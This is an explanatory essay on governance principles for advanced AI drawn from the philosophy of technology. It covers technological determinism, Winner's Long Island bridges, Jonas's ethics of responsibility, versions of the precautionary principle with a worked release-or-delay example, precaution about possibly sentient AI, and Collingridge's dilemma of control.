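# Governance principles for advanced AI drawn from the philosophy of technology

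## What a governance principle is and where philosophy comes in

Governance principles for advanced AI are general statements of how companies and governments should make decisions about the most capable AI systems. Examples include "keep humans in control" and "prefer decisions that can be undone." Many of these principles predate the systems they now apply to and come from the philosophy of technology, which studies what technology is, how it shapes people and power, and who is responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* entry describes the philosopher Carl Mitcham's distinction between engineers' own attempts at a philosophy of their work and a humanities strand. Questions about power and responsibility belong mostly to the humanities strand.

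Advanced AI means general-purpose models that can write, program, reason and carry out long tasks, at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train these models. In training, a developer runs vast quantities of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer can then use the model internally, to write software or help build the next model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. It can release the model as an online service, which it can alter or switch off, or publish the weights, which anyone can then copy and nobody can recall. A law that applies only at release does not cover training or internal use, although someone could steal the weights at either stage.

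### From a value to a commitment

People often use "value", "principle", "rule" and "commitment" as if they were interchangeable. The differences are easiest to see in one example.

A value is something people care about, such as being able to correct mistakes, but it does not specify what to do. A governance principle turns the value into general guidance, such as preferring decisions that can be undone. A rule applies the principle to a type of case, such as requiring developers to offer a new model as an online service before publishing its weights. An institutional commitment ties the rule to a named body and stated circumstances, in a form that others can check. A hypothetical example is a developer's promise that whenever one of its models passes a stated score on a test of hacking ability, it will keep the weights on its own servers for twelve months and have an outside auditor inspect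 the servers every quarter.

People tend to agree less about specific rules than about the principles behind them. Almost everyone wants to be able to correct mistakes, but supporters of open publication could accept that principle and still reject a rule restricting the publication of model weights. Correcting a mistake requires finding it and undoing it. Publishing the weights helps with finding mistakes, because thousands of outside researchers can look for them, but makes undoing them harder, because published weights cannot be recalled. Two people who share a principle can therefore disagree about what it requires, which is one reason a company's endorsement of a principle is weak evidence of how it will act.

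### Does technology follow its own course?

Guidance about decisions is useful only if the decisions make a difference. Technological determinists hold that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to the results. The sociologists and historians who developed the social shaping approach in the 1980s disagreed. They held that people make choices, sometimes without noticing, when they design devices and direct research, and that other choices would have led to other technologies.

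*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives a strong determinist account of AI. Barnett and colleagues write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they close by inviting readers to apply for jobs there. They argue that "the tech tree is discovered, not forged", meaning that each invention depends on earlier ones and follows soon after they are in place. Their first evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Their second is convergence between societies that had no contact. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency and a standing army. Barnett and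 colleagues conclude that a society can refuse a technology only when it has a good substitute, as it has for nuclear power. They also conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it gives a quick and overwhelming advantage, as nuclear weapons did. They explain the apparent exception of human cloning by arguing that its competitive benefits would take decades or longer to arrive.

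Luke Drago, co-founder of an AI start-up with a different plan for the industry, replied in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, even though they had long paved roads. He adds that renewable energy could not compete with coal until governments and investors paid for years of development. Drago also objects that Barnett and colleagues change their claim. They first say that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions exist, but later defend only the claim that nobody can hold back technologies with a decisive advantage. If any technology that a society declines then counts as lacking such an advantage, no case could refute the theory.

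Simultaneous discovery supports a narrower conclusion than the one Barnett and colleagues draw. Hall and Héroult worked from the same chemistry, in industrial economies with a demand for cheap aluminium. Their case suggests that removing one inventor changes little, but it doesn't show what happens when a whole society invests in something else. Social forces can also shape a technology without the public choosing it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than natural gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers' choices decades ago.

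Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different scales. Over centuries, competition leaves armed rivals little choice about technology, because states that reject a stronger weapon risk defeat by states that adopt it. There is far more choice within one industry over five years. The historian Thomas Hughes added that choice narrows as a technology ages, because a large system gathers what he called momentum. American cities, for example, grew up around the car, and their residents now have few ways to do without one.

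Barnett and colleagues allow that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. This is a large concession, because most governance principles concern when a technology arrives, who controls it and on what conditions. Only a principle of permanently forgoing a technology depends on the stronger claim that societies can do so. Belief in inevitability also has political effects, since there seems little reason to ask the public about an outcome nobody can alter. Dotson (2015) treats the antidemocratic slant of determinism as well established, and extends the criticism to "permissionless innovation", the doctrine that inventors should by default be free to try things without prior approval.

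### Are artefacts neutral?

The other old dispute is about whether technologies themselves can be good or bad. According to the neutrality thesis, a knife is neither, and moral judgement applies only to what people do with it, whether they peel an orange or commit murder. Miller reports in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that philosophers of technology widely reject this thesis, but that it remains common among the public and developers. If the thesis is true, governance should concentrate on users, whereas if it is false, designers bear some moral responsibility for their product even before anyone uses it.

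The philosopher Joseph Pitt has made the fullest case for neutrality. As Miller reconstructs it, Pitt argues that an artefact contains values in an interesting sense only if people can identify those values by examining it. He argues that they cannot, so either artefacts contain no values or the claim that they do is trivial. Pitt challenges readers to find the value in the blueprint of a road bridge, which shows the height of the arch and the depth of the roadbed with nothing to mark either as a moral choice.

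The bridge Pitt had in mind comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Daedalus, 1980), in which the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that artefacts can have politics in two senses. In the first, the design or arrangement of a device settles a dispute in a community. Winner's best-known example is some two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Robert Moses, the official who built much of modern New York, supposedly ordered them built low so that buses could not pass and poor and black New Yorkers could not reach the beaches. Another example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which suited large farms and drove small growers out of business, although nobody had plotted against them.

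Winner's other sense covers technologies that require, or are strongly compatible with, a particular kind of political order, however they are designed in detail. The atom bomb is the clearest case, because a weapon so lethal requires a centralised chain of command. Winner also asked whether such an order stays within the operation of the technology, as with discipline in a power plant, or spreads to the society around it. The two senses call for different remedies, because a community can rebuild a bridge that excludes people, but if a technology cannot exist without a rigid hierarchy, the only real choice is whether to have it.

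The bridge story became a standard example before historians and sociologists began to doubt it. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced it to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, where it rested on two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other was with a planner who had measured a bridge at eleven feet above the kerb. Joerges answered that American parkways were generally closed to buses and lorries, with one exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses. A railway and ordinary roads also served Long Island, and engineers told Joerges that higher bridges would have cost much more.

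Later measurements revived the story in part. History News Network's *Fact Check*, an extract from a Washington Post article, describes how the planning historian Thomas Campanella, who had doubted the story, compared 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Those on Moses's road were substantially lower, and Campanella concluded that Shapiro had told the truth. The historian Kenneth Jackson still says that Caro is wrong, and cites the landscape architect in charge of the design, who attributed the height to cost. The measurements suggest that Moses did not simply follow the usual practice, but they cannot show why he built lower. The evidence for his motive is still mainly one engineer's memory.

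Miller takes the story as true for the sake of argument and offers a test that meets Pitt's challenge. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if certain physical features are necessary to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. City benches with high bars between the seats seem to meet these conditions, since the bars stop homeless people from lying down. A sea dike, an example Miller takes from the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, is an easier case because its function, protection from flooding, can hardly be separated from the value of safety. The Long Island bridges are a harder case because they fail the third condition if cost explains their height. Miller's test is only a sufficient condition, so failing it would not prove the bridges neutral. But the case shows that a claim about values in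 a design can depend heavily on ordinary historical facts.

Miller is more cautious about arguments from experience, because the same object can affect people in opposite ways. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that a gun changes the situation by making its holder a potential gunman. Miller carried a rifle through about three years of military service, and it felt to him only like a heavy broomstick. But the American educator Geoffrey Canada remembered that carrying a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx made him feel like a superhero.

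Miller thinks this matters for governance because artefacts last, so the values built into them continue to have effects after the designers have gone. The bridges illustrate this even on Joerges's account. A legislature could quickly lift a ban on buses, but the low bridges would still keep them out. The dispute has since moved on to software. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) return to Winner's bridges and extend the analysis to social media algorithms. A papal encyclical of 2026 also denies that technology is neutral.

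### How two premises yield a principle

Neither dispute produces a principle by itself. That bridges outlast laws is a fact, and no duty follows from a fact alone. The arguments for governance principles usually join a claim about how technology behaves to a moral premise. For "prefer decisions that can be undone", the argument runs:

1. People often discover the harm a powerful technology does only after it has spread, when reversing course is slow and expensive.
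2. People who make decisions on behalf of others ought to keep the means of correcting their mistakes.
3. Therefore, between options of similar merit, they ought to prefer the one that they can undo.

The first premise is a version of what David Collingridge called the dilemma of control. Someone who rejects it can accept the second premise and still reject the conclusion. If engineers could reliably foresee the effects of a new model, they could pick the right option at the start and would have little need to keep that choice reversible. A determinist can also reject the conclusion by arguing that, if rivals will build the same model within months, a developer that withdraws its own removes one product but not the technology.

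One can also accept the first premise and reject the second. Someone who cares only about the total expected benefit may agree that a release is irreversible and still favour it, because more people would die if it were delayed. Barnett and colleagues offer support for both objections. They call full automation inevitable, and they also call it desirable, pointing to medical cures that could extend billions of lives. These two claims need separate answers. Drago's history of renewable energy bears on whether people can steer technology, but not on whether they should slow it down.

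Rejecting an argument does not show that its conclusion is false, since a different premise may support the same conclusion. An economist who recognises no special duty to keep corrections possible might still want to keep an option open while better information arrives. That reasoning supports a weaker principle, which stops applying once the losses from waiting exceed the value of the information. Even the stronger principle, which includes the duty, is only a preference for keeping corrections possible, so it leaves room for cases like the eradication of smallpox, which was valuable because it was meant to be permanent.

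### Five questions for a commitment

A sound argument for a principle doesn't establish that anyone has to follow it. Five questions distinguish a commitment from a principle, and the invented promise about hacking ability contains answers to four of them.

| Question | "Prefer decisions that can be undone" | The invented promise |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody in particular | One named developer |
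| What triggers the duty? | Any decision | A model passes a stated score on a test of hacking ability |
| What must that body do? | Give weight to reversibility | Keep the weights on its own servers for twelve months |
| Who checks? | Nobody | An outside auditor, every quarter |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

A promise can count as a commitment without an answer to the last question, because a named body still has to do a stated thing and others can see whether it did. But the developer in the example could publish the weights after a month and lose only some of its reputation. A fine, a cancelled contract or a court order would give it a stronger reason to keep the promise. The other answers can be weak too, because a developer that chooses the test, sets the score and pays the auditor still controls most of the decision.

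## Responsibility for the future and the precautionary principle, from 1979

The argument for preferring reversible decisions assumes that someone will be around to reverse them. Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, thought that modern technology had made this uncertain. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, he argued that people now have a duty to ensure that humanity continues. The book reached far more readers than academic philosophy usually does. *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (Ferguson, 2025) describes its influence on the German Green Party and quotes Jonas's recollection that members of every party invoked his name in the Bundestag.

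### From a longer reach to a new imperative

The core of the argument goes back to a lecture Jonas gave in 1972. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) opens with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in praise of human cleverness. In the chorus, people cross the winter sea and plough the earth year after year, but the earth never wears out and the sea never runs out of fish. Jonas thought earlier moral philosophy had shared this picture. If people could do nature no lasting damage, their treatment of it required skill but raised no moral question. On this view, people had duties only to others alive at the same time, and the good or harm an act did was soon apparent. Nobody blamed a person for the remote effects of a well-meant and well-considered act. Recognising one's duty therefore required no science, and Kant could hold that ordinary intelligence was enough.

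Modern technology, Jonas argued, has lengthened the reach of action. Its effects can cover the planet, last for generations and prove irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions that its predecessors created and that past experience does little to explain. Knowing the consequences becomes a duty, but people cannot fully meet it, because their power to act grows faster than their power to predict. Jonas concluded that ignorance of the ultimate effects is itself a reason for restraint. (Collingridge, writing a year after the book, concluded instead that decision-makers should stop relying on prediction and keep their choices easy to correct.)

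Limited foresight does not necessarily remove responsibility. Berdinesen (2017), in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, lists three conditions for holding someone responsible: the act affects the world, the person controls the act, and the person can foresee its consequences to some extent. Because the third condition requires only some foresight, a chemical company that cannot forecast what a new compound will do in the ocean over fifty years may still meet it by knowing that the compound is toxic and does not break down.

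Jonas then asked whether existing moral theory could supply a duty to distant generations. Kant's test is whether a person could will the principle behind an action as a law for everyone without self-contradiction. Jonas replied that a person could will, without contradiction, that humanity should end, or that the living should secure their happiness through the misery of their descendants. He therefore proposed a new imperative, which requires people to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life" or, stated negatively, are not "destructive of the future possibility of such life." Jonas treated the two versions as one command, and the negative wording makes clear that it does not restrict most ordinary choices.

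Jonas addressed the imperative to governments, since few private acts could threaten humanity. He also saw that governments might ignore it, because elected representatives answer to present interests and "the non-existent has no lobby."

### The heuristics of fear

In 1973 Jonas wrote that fear restrains people from acts that may soon harm them but fails when the harm is distant, and he wondered whether anything less than a sense of the sacred could restrain them then. In his 1979 book he proposed that people should deliberately produce the missing fear, a method he called a "heuristics of fear" (a heuristic is an aid to discovery).

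The method involves two duties. People must work out and vividly imagine the distant effects of a technology, and they must then let what they imagine move them, even though it will happen to strangers. Ferguson argues that the duty to fear is best understood as a duty to perform acts of imagination that may change people's feelings, since people can choose to imagine something but can't feel afraid on command.

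Jonas also thought that fear could reveal what people value. In the 1973 essay he imagined authorities giving drugs to schoolchildren to make them willing to learn. Someone who recoils from this discovers that they care whether children learn from motives of their own, even if they had never put that into words.

Jonas concluded that when forecasts differ, decision-makers should give more weight to the one that warns of catastrophe, because so much is at stake. People may gamble with much that belongs to them, but nobody may stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole", as Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes him. Humanity can manage without most improvements, so the hope of one cannot justify that wager.

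Jonas also defended alarmists against ridicule. He argued that a prophecy of doom is meant to prevent the doom, so it is unfair to mock the prophet when nothing happens. That is true when people heeded the warning, but a false alarm can end the same way, which makes warnings hard to test. Telling the two apart requires evidence of the danger itself, such as a measured thinning of the ozone layer. Jonas's rule does not require such evidence. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, observes that for Jonas the mere possibility of the worst case is enough, and its probability is not decisive. Under that rule, people could block almost anything by imagining a catastrophe it might cause.

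### Why humanity ought to continue

The book's argument depends on Jonas's rejection of the common view that no duty follows from a fact alone. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021), a paper in the journal Philosophy World Democracy, reconstructs his reasoning as follows. Every organism must continually keep itself alive, so its own existence matters to it. Purpose and value therefore exist in nature and are more than human projections. A world that can contain value is better than no world, because without a world nothing can be good or bad. When a living thing is vulnerable and within someone's power, that person has a responsibility for its good.

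The clearest case is a newborn baby. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, quotes Jonas's remark that the baby's "mere breathing" addresses an "ought" to the people around it. Parents owe it care although it has done nothing for them and may never repay them. Duties can therefore exist without reciprocity, which matters because future generations can do nothing for the living. Jonas finally extends the argument from the baby to the species. As far as anyone knows, only human beings can take responsibility for anything, so their first responsibility is to ensure that such beings continue to exist. They owe this to what he called the idea of Man, and only indirectly to particular future people.

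*Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that Jonas's theory would not be universally valid if even one person felt no responsibility in front of a newborn. This objection is weak, since most people would conclude that something was wrong with that person. The step from the newborn to the unborn is more doubtful, because a neglected baby suffers but people who are never born don't suffer from not existing. Jonas justifies this step with the idea of Man, so his argument depends most on his metaphysics where the example of the baby no longer supports it. Bertrand thinks that Jonas never showed such a rational metaphysics to be possible, and that it rests on religious ideas.

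Someone who rejects the metaphysics can still accept the imperative. A utilitarian may want humanity to continue because future people could be happy, and a parent may want it for the sake of grandchildren. They would disagree with Jonas about what to give up for it, though, and his book offers little help with that question. Chernilo asks what the imperative requires of people who cannot lead a decent life now unless they use up resources that later generations will need.

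"Genuine human life" is also vague. Berdinesen takes it to cover autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability, any of which could conflict with the others. Jonas gave the phrase more content when he attacked the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who hoped that technology would remove drudgery until work and hobby became the same thing. According to Claremont Review of Books, Jonas replied that people in such a world would lose their dignity because they would know that what they did made no real difference. His reply would also count against Mechanize's aim of automating the whole economy. But someone who hates their job could reasonably find Bloch's world the more human one, and Jonas's imperative cannot settle whether that person or Jonas is right.

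The book's politics have drawn the sharpest criticism. Jonas doubted that democracies could restrain themselves for the sake of the future. Chernilo describes him as favouring a benevolent technocracy, and as wrongly impressed by how efficiently socialist planners used scarce resources. Jonas also considered whether leaders might need a "noble lie", Plato's term for a useful myth that rulers tell the public. Dinneen (2014) replies in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that these passages apply the heuristics of fear to politics. On this reading, Jonas described a tyranny so that readers would change their habits freely and never need one. This reading fits his method, but it leaves him with no positive account of who should decide. Chernilo also points out a tension in the technocratic reading. If future people matter because they will be able to govern themselves, it is odd to protect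 them by taking that power away from people who have it now.

### The precautionary principle

Dinneen reports general agreement that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, the idea that serious or irreversible threats can justify protective action before the harm is scientifically certain. Jonas never used the name, and German environmental policy already contained a *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of "care beforehand", in the 1970s. Bertrand also stresses how far the principle differs from Jonas's own view. Precautionary measures are provisional, and officials adjust them to costs and new research. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away, and he wanted an absolute duty.

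The principle entered international law in 1985 with a convention to protect the ozone layer, and many versions followed. The best known is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' Earth Summit in 1992. A stronger one came from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and campaigners at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in 1998. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that such versions all describe a threat, a standard of evidence and a response.

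| | Rio (1992) | Wingspread (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Standard of evidence | Full scientific certainty is unnecessary | Some links between cause and effect may remain unproven |
| Required response | States may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Someone must take precautions, and those who propose the activity bear the burden of proof |

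The Rio version is weaker than it looks because it removes only one excuse for delay. A government can comply with it and still do nothing by arguing that the available measures cost too much. Under the Wingspread version, a modest threat is enough to require action, and the company, rather than the public, has the burden of proof about whether its product is safe.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted the weak form but attacked the strong one. He argued that precautions have risks too, so a rule against risky action forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who withholds a new drug until trials have removed all doubt protects some patients from side effects, but others die waiting for it. A country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the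 risks. They care more about losing what they have than about missing a gain, and they notice dangers that come easily to mind.

Origgi (2014) replies that fear of loss is a respectable guide. She argues that people everywhere are averse to losses and that this has not harmed human societies, so a public principle based on this aversion should not count as a mere error. This may show that the fear is not irrational, but it does not remove the contradiction. Fear of loss leads people to prefer the option that keeps what they already have, so it gives the regulator no basis for deciding whether to approve the drug if patients stand to lose their lives either way.

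### When to guard against the worst case

A better answer is to restrict the principle to cases in which it gives a definite verdict. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, tried this in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He began with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is absurd, because the worst outcome of crossing a road is death and nobody would ever go out. Gardiner took from John Rawls three conditions under which maximin is reasonable, and added one of his own:

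1. Decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities, or good reason to discount what they have.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes they could not accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The principle applies only to realistic outcomes, a restriction that Jonas's rule lacks. Its conditions also make it much narrower than the Wingspread version, since many threats to health are tolerable and have known probabilities.

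In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel keeps the three-part structure but lets the parts vary from case to case, provided that the resulting precaution is proportionate. Proportionality requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that if several precautions pass that test, decision-makers should choose the one with the lowest cost. The consistency test responds to Sunstein's objection. If there is some evidence that a pesticide causes cancer and equally good evidence that banning it would spread malaria, a regulator cannot use that standard of evidence to justify the ban.

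An example with invented numbers shows how these rules work. A developer must either release a newly trained model now or delay it for a year of further tests. The model is either sound or has a hidden flaw that would cause a catastrophe after release. The tests would reveal any flaw, and the developer would then scrap the model. The figures stand for benefit or harm to the public, in arbitrary units.

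| | The model is sound | The model has a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −10,000 |
| Delay for a year | +80 | 0 |

To find the expected value of an option, the developer multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. If *p* is the probability of a flaw, then:

- the expected value of release is 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p*, or 100 − 10,100*p*
- the expected value of delay is 80(1 − *p*), or 80 − 80*p*

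Release has the higher expected value when *p*, the chance of a flaw, is below 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. If *p* is 0.1%, release is worth 89.9 and delay 79.9. If *p* is 1%, release is worth −1 and delay 79.2. A developer who relies on expected value therefore has to know whether *p* is nearer to 0.1% or 1%. A developer who uses maximin doesn't need to know this. The worst outcome of release is −10,000 and the worst outcome of delay is 0, so that developer should delay.

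Whether the developer may use maximin depends on Gardiner's conditions. Suppose experts' estimates of *p* run from 0.1% to 1%, with no good way to choose between them, and earlier models had similar flaws. The probabilities are then unreliable, the danger is realistic and the loss is plainly unacceptable. The condition about gains is harder to meet. Delay guarantees only 0, so the developer must care little about gains of up to 100. That is plausible if the units measure convenience, but much less so if they measure lives, as they would for Barnett and colleagues, who expect automation to bring medical cures.

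The comparison changes if, during the year of delay, there is also a probability *q* that criminals will exploit weaknesses in vital software that the model would have helped to repair. The loss would again be 10,000, in place of whatever delay would otherwise have brought. Both options now have the same worst outcome, so maximin does not favor either. Expected value can still rank them, but the ranking depends on two uncertain probabilities, *p* and *q*. With *p* at 1%, release is still worth −1. Delay is worth 28.8 if *q* is 0.5%, which is better than release, but −21.6 if *q* is 1%, which is worse. Making one catastrophe slightly smaller than the other would break the tie under maximin, but the choice would then depend on estimating the size of catastrophes more precisely than anyone can.

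Sunstein's objection now applies in full, because a rule that forbids any realistic risk of losing 10,000 forbids both release and delay. Such a rule also fails Steel's consistency test. The developer could raise the standard of evidence, as long as the same standard applies to the flaw and to the criminals' attack. If only the evidence for the flaw meets that standard, precaution again favours delay. A third option might also reduce both dangers, such as giving the model only to teams that repair software while the tests continue. Finding such an option takes knowledge of software and security that no version of the principle provides.

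Much of the public argument over AI has the same structure as the altered example, because both sides can describe their position as the cautious one. People who call for a pause in development stress the worst outcome of continuing, and their opponents point to the diseases that would go uncured or the rivals who would not stop.

### Precaution for AI that might be sentient

A separate group of philosophers applies precaution to harm that people might do to AI systems. An entity is sentient if it has experiences that feel good or bad to it, such as pleasure or pain. If some AI systems are or become sentient, their owners could unknowingly make enormous numbers of them suffer. If they are not sentient, resources spent on protecting them could have gone to people and animals.

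There is no agreed test for consciousness in AI. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) describes a well-known assessment in which Patrick Butlin and colleagues compared AI designs with six scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate but thought that future systems might qualify. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that existing AI agents may be conscious if one of those theories is correct. Rost also cites a survey of 67 specialists whose median estimate was a 20% chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2030. Such estimates show that informed people take the possibility seriously, but they are poor measures of the probability because the specialists have no confirmed case to learn from.

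The philosopher Jonathan Birch developed the fullest precautionary approach in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which also covers animals, human foetuses and brain tissue grown in laboratories. Birch calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people design precautions. Candidates are owed proportionate precautions, meaning ones that are acceptable in principle, reduce the risk enough, impose no more burden than necessary and are consistent with the treatment of similar cases. Because these judgements involve values as well as science, Birch would give them to panels of ordinary citizens informed by experts. This answers a worry that Jonas left open, that precautions would depend on rule by experts.

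Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks the precautionary approach fails when applied to AI. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) argues that any precautionary principle needs a probability threshold above which precautions begin. Estimates of AI sentience have wide margins of error, so people often cannot tell which side of the threshold a system is on. If the threshold were 10% and the best estimate for a model were 15%, give or take 10 points, the true figure could be on either side. Better research would normally narrow the margin, but McClelland doubts that it will here, because nobody can explain why any physical process produces experience.

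The objection is serious, but it doesn't rule out every threshold. Laws often set limits on quantities that officials measure imperfectly, and legislators can say in advance how to treat doubtful cases. A panel could count a model as a candidate whenever the upper end of its range passes the threshold. It could also scale precautions to the estimate, so that small errors would matter less. But using the upper end would bring in many systems that feel nothing, and a sliding scale still needs an estimate that people have some reason to trust. Birch's threshold is also a non-numerical judgement about what it would be irresponsible to ignore. This avoids false precision, but two careful panels could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

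The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. McClelland objects that people disagree about which systems might be conscious, since some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models and others do not. He suggests asking instead whether a system has valenced states, meaning states that would feel good or bad if the system were conscious. Sharks see in one colour channel, so a biologist can conclude that they have no experience of colour without deciding whether they are conscious. Similarly, an AI without valenced states could not suffer, even if it were conscious. McClelland concludes that developers should avoid building AI that has such states.

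McClelland's version raises a question that experiments can address, but it may require giving up more than he acknowledges. He places the burden on critics to show that progress requires AI with valenced states. Yet he also cites research that found "functional emotions" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. If these count as valenced states, his rule would already have excluded a widely used commercial system. The model may instead have only learned from human writing to behave as if it had feelings. Researchers need a way to tell the difference, and McClelland accepts that they don't yet have a reliable one.

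Protecting AI can also conflict with protecting people. A ban on tests that might distress a model would make it harder to find out whether the model behaves dangerously under pressure. A precautionary principle broad enough to count both dangers could recommend both for and against the ban, which is the inconsistency Steel's test is meant to detect.

Butlin and Theodoros Lappas avoid the need for a single threshold in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025). They address five principles to organisations whose work might produce conscious AI, whether or not that is the aim:

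- Research should aim to prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI and to understand the benefits and risks of consciousness in AI.
- Organisations should try to build conscious AI only if this contributes significantly to those aims and they have effective ways to limit suffering.
- They should proceed in phases towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, with strict safety procedures and advice from outside experts.
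- They should share what they learn, except where it could help irresponsible people to create conscious systems and mistreat them.
- They should avoid overconfident or misleading public statements about whether they understand or can create conscious AI.

Working in phases makes error margins less damaging. An organisation only has to judge whether its next system is more likely to be conscious than its last, and it can stop before the difference becomes large. But it could take many small steps that each look harmless and reach a system it would never have agreed to build at the start. The outside experts are meant to prevent this, although under the principles they only advise.

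Butlin and Lappas want organisations to adopt the principles voluntarily and in public, but they name no one to check compliance and no penalty for a breach. Governments have done little to prepare for the possibility of sentient AI. Rost scored 31 jurisdictions on their readiness, and the United Kingdom came first with 49 points out of 100. Rost used a language model to help produce the scores and calls them preliminary, so small differences between countries mean little. The United Kingdom's lead comes partly from the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which set up a permanent committee to examine how government policy affects sentient animals. The Act covers vertebrates and some invertebrates, such as octopuses and crabs, and Parliament would have to pass new legislation to extend it to software.

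## Governing technology whose effects cannot be foreseen, from 1980

Precaution works best against a danger that somebody can already describe. The developer in the earlier example did not know how likely a hidden flaw was, but did know what to look for. With many inventions, nobody can list the possible outcomes. The engineers who built the first cars, for instance, could hardly have weighed the risk that cities would come to depend on them. David Collingridge called this condition ignorance, and *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) is about how to make decisions under it.

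### The dilemma of control

Collingridge began with a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow." The early lack of knowledge and the later difficulty of control are separate problems, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

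The dilemma resembles the "pacing problem" that the writer Larry Downes described in 2009, in which technology changes faster than law. Faster lawmaking would solve the pacing problem but not the dilemma, because in the first year of a new technology a parliament would still not know which statute to pass.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that four decades of regulation refute the dilemma if it is taken literally to mean that nobody can ever govern technology well. One reason regulation can work is that new machines often do harm in familiar ways. A new type of engine still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand, so regulators can foresee the pollution even if they can foresee little else. They usually act late, when millions of dirty cars are already on the road, but they tend to catch up.

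Nuclear power and civil aviation are more surprising successes, because serious accidents in both are rare and have complicated causes. Knowledge was poor, but control was relatively easy because competent organisations ran the systems and built in several layers of protection. Projected deaths from radiation after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 are close to zero, although the evacuation around Fukushima caused about fifty deaths. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident, and about 4,000 more may die early from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

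Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma. These figures rebut the fear that reactors would prove catastrophic, but not his complaint that reactors are inflexible, since even a perfectly safe reactor can be a mistake that takes decades and a great deal of money to undo.

The article also identifies risks that remain hard to manage, including those that depend on how people respond to a technology and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI poses both kinds. Whether a chatbot helps or harms schoolchildren depends partly on what they stop doing for themselves, and there is no physical emission to measure, as there is with exhaust gas.

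### Decisions that are easy to correct

Later writers cited the dilemma far more often than they discussed Collingridge's answer to it, as Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Collingridge took the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists can never prove a theory true but can discover that it is false, and applied it to decisions. He rejected what he called the justificationist view, that a decision is rational only if its makers can fully justify it beforehand. Nobody can do that under ignorance, and he thought that assigning probabilities merely hid the ignorance. He argued that decision-makers should instead choose options whose errors they can find quickly and correct cheaply. He called this property corrigibility.

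He offered several criteria for comparing options:

- People should go on looking for mistakes after the decision, for as long as debate remains possible.
- The control cost, meaning the cost of applying a remedy, should be low. If nobody can estimate it, an option with low fixed costs is safer, because its owners lose less if it fails.
- The outcome should be insensitive to error. People should be able to find and remedy a mistake soon, and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly.
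- The decision should keep other options open, so that society does not rely on a single technology.

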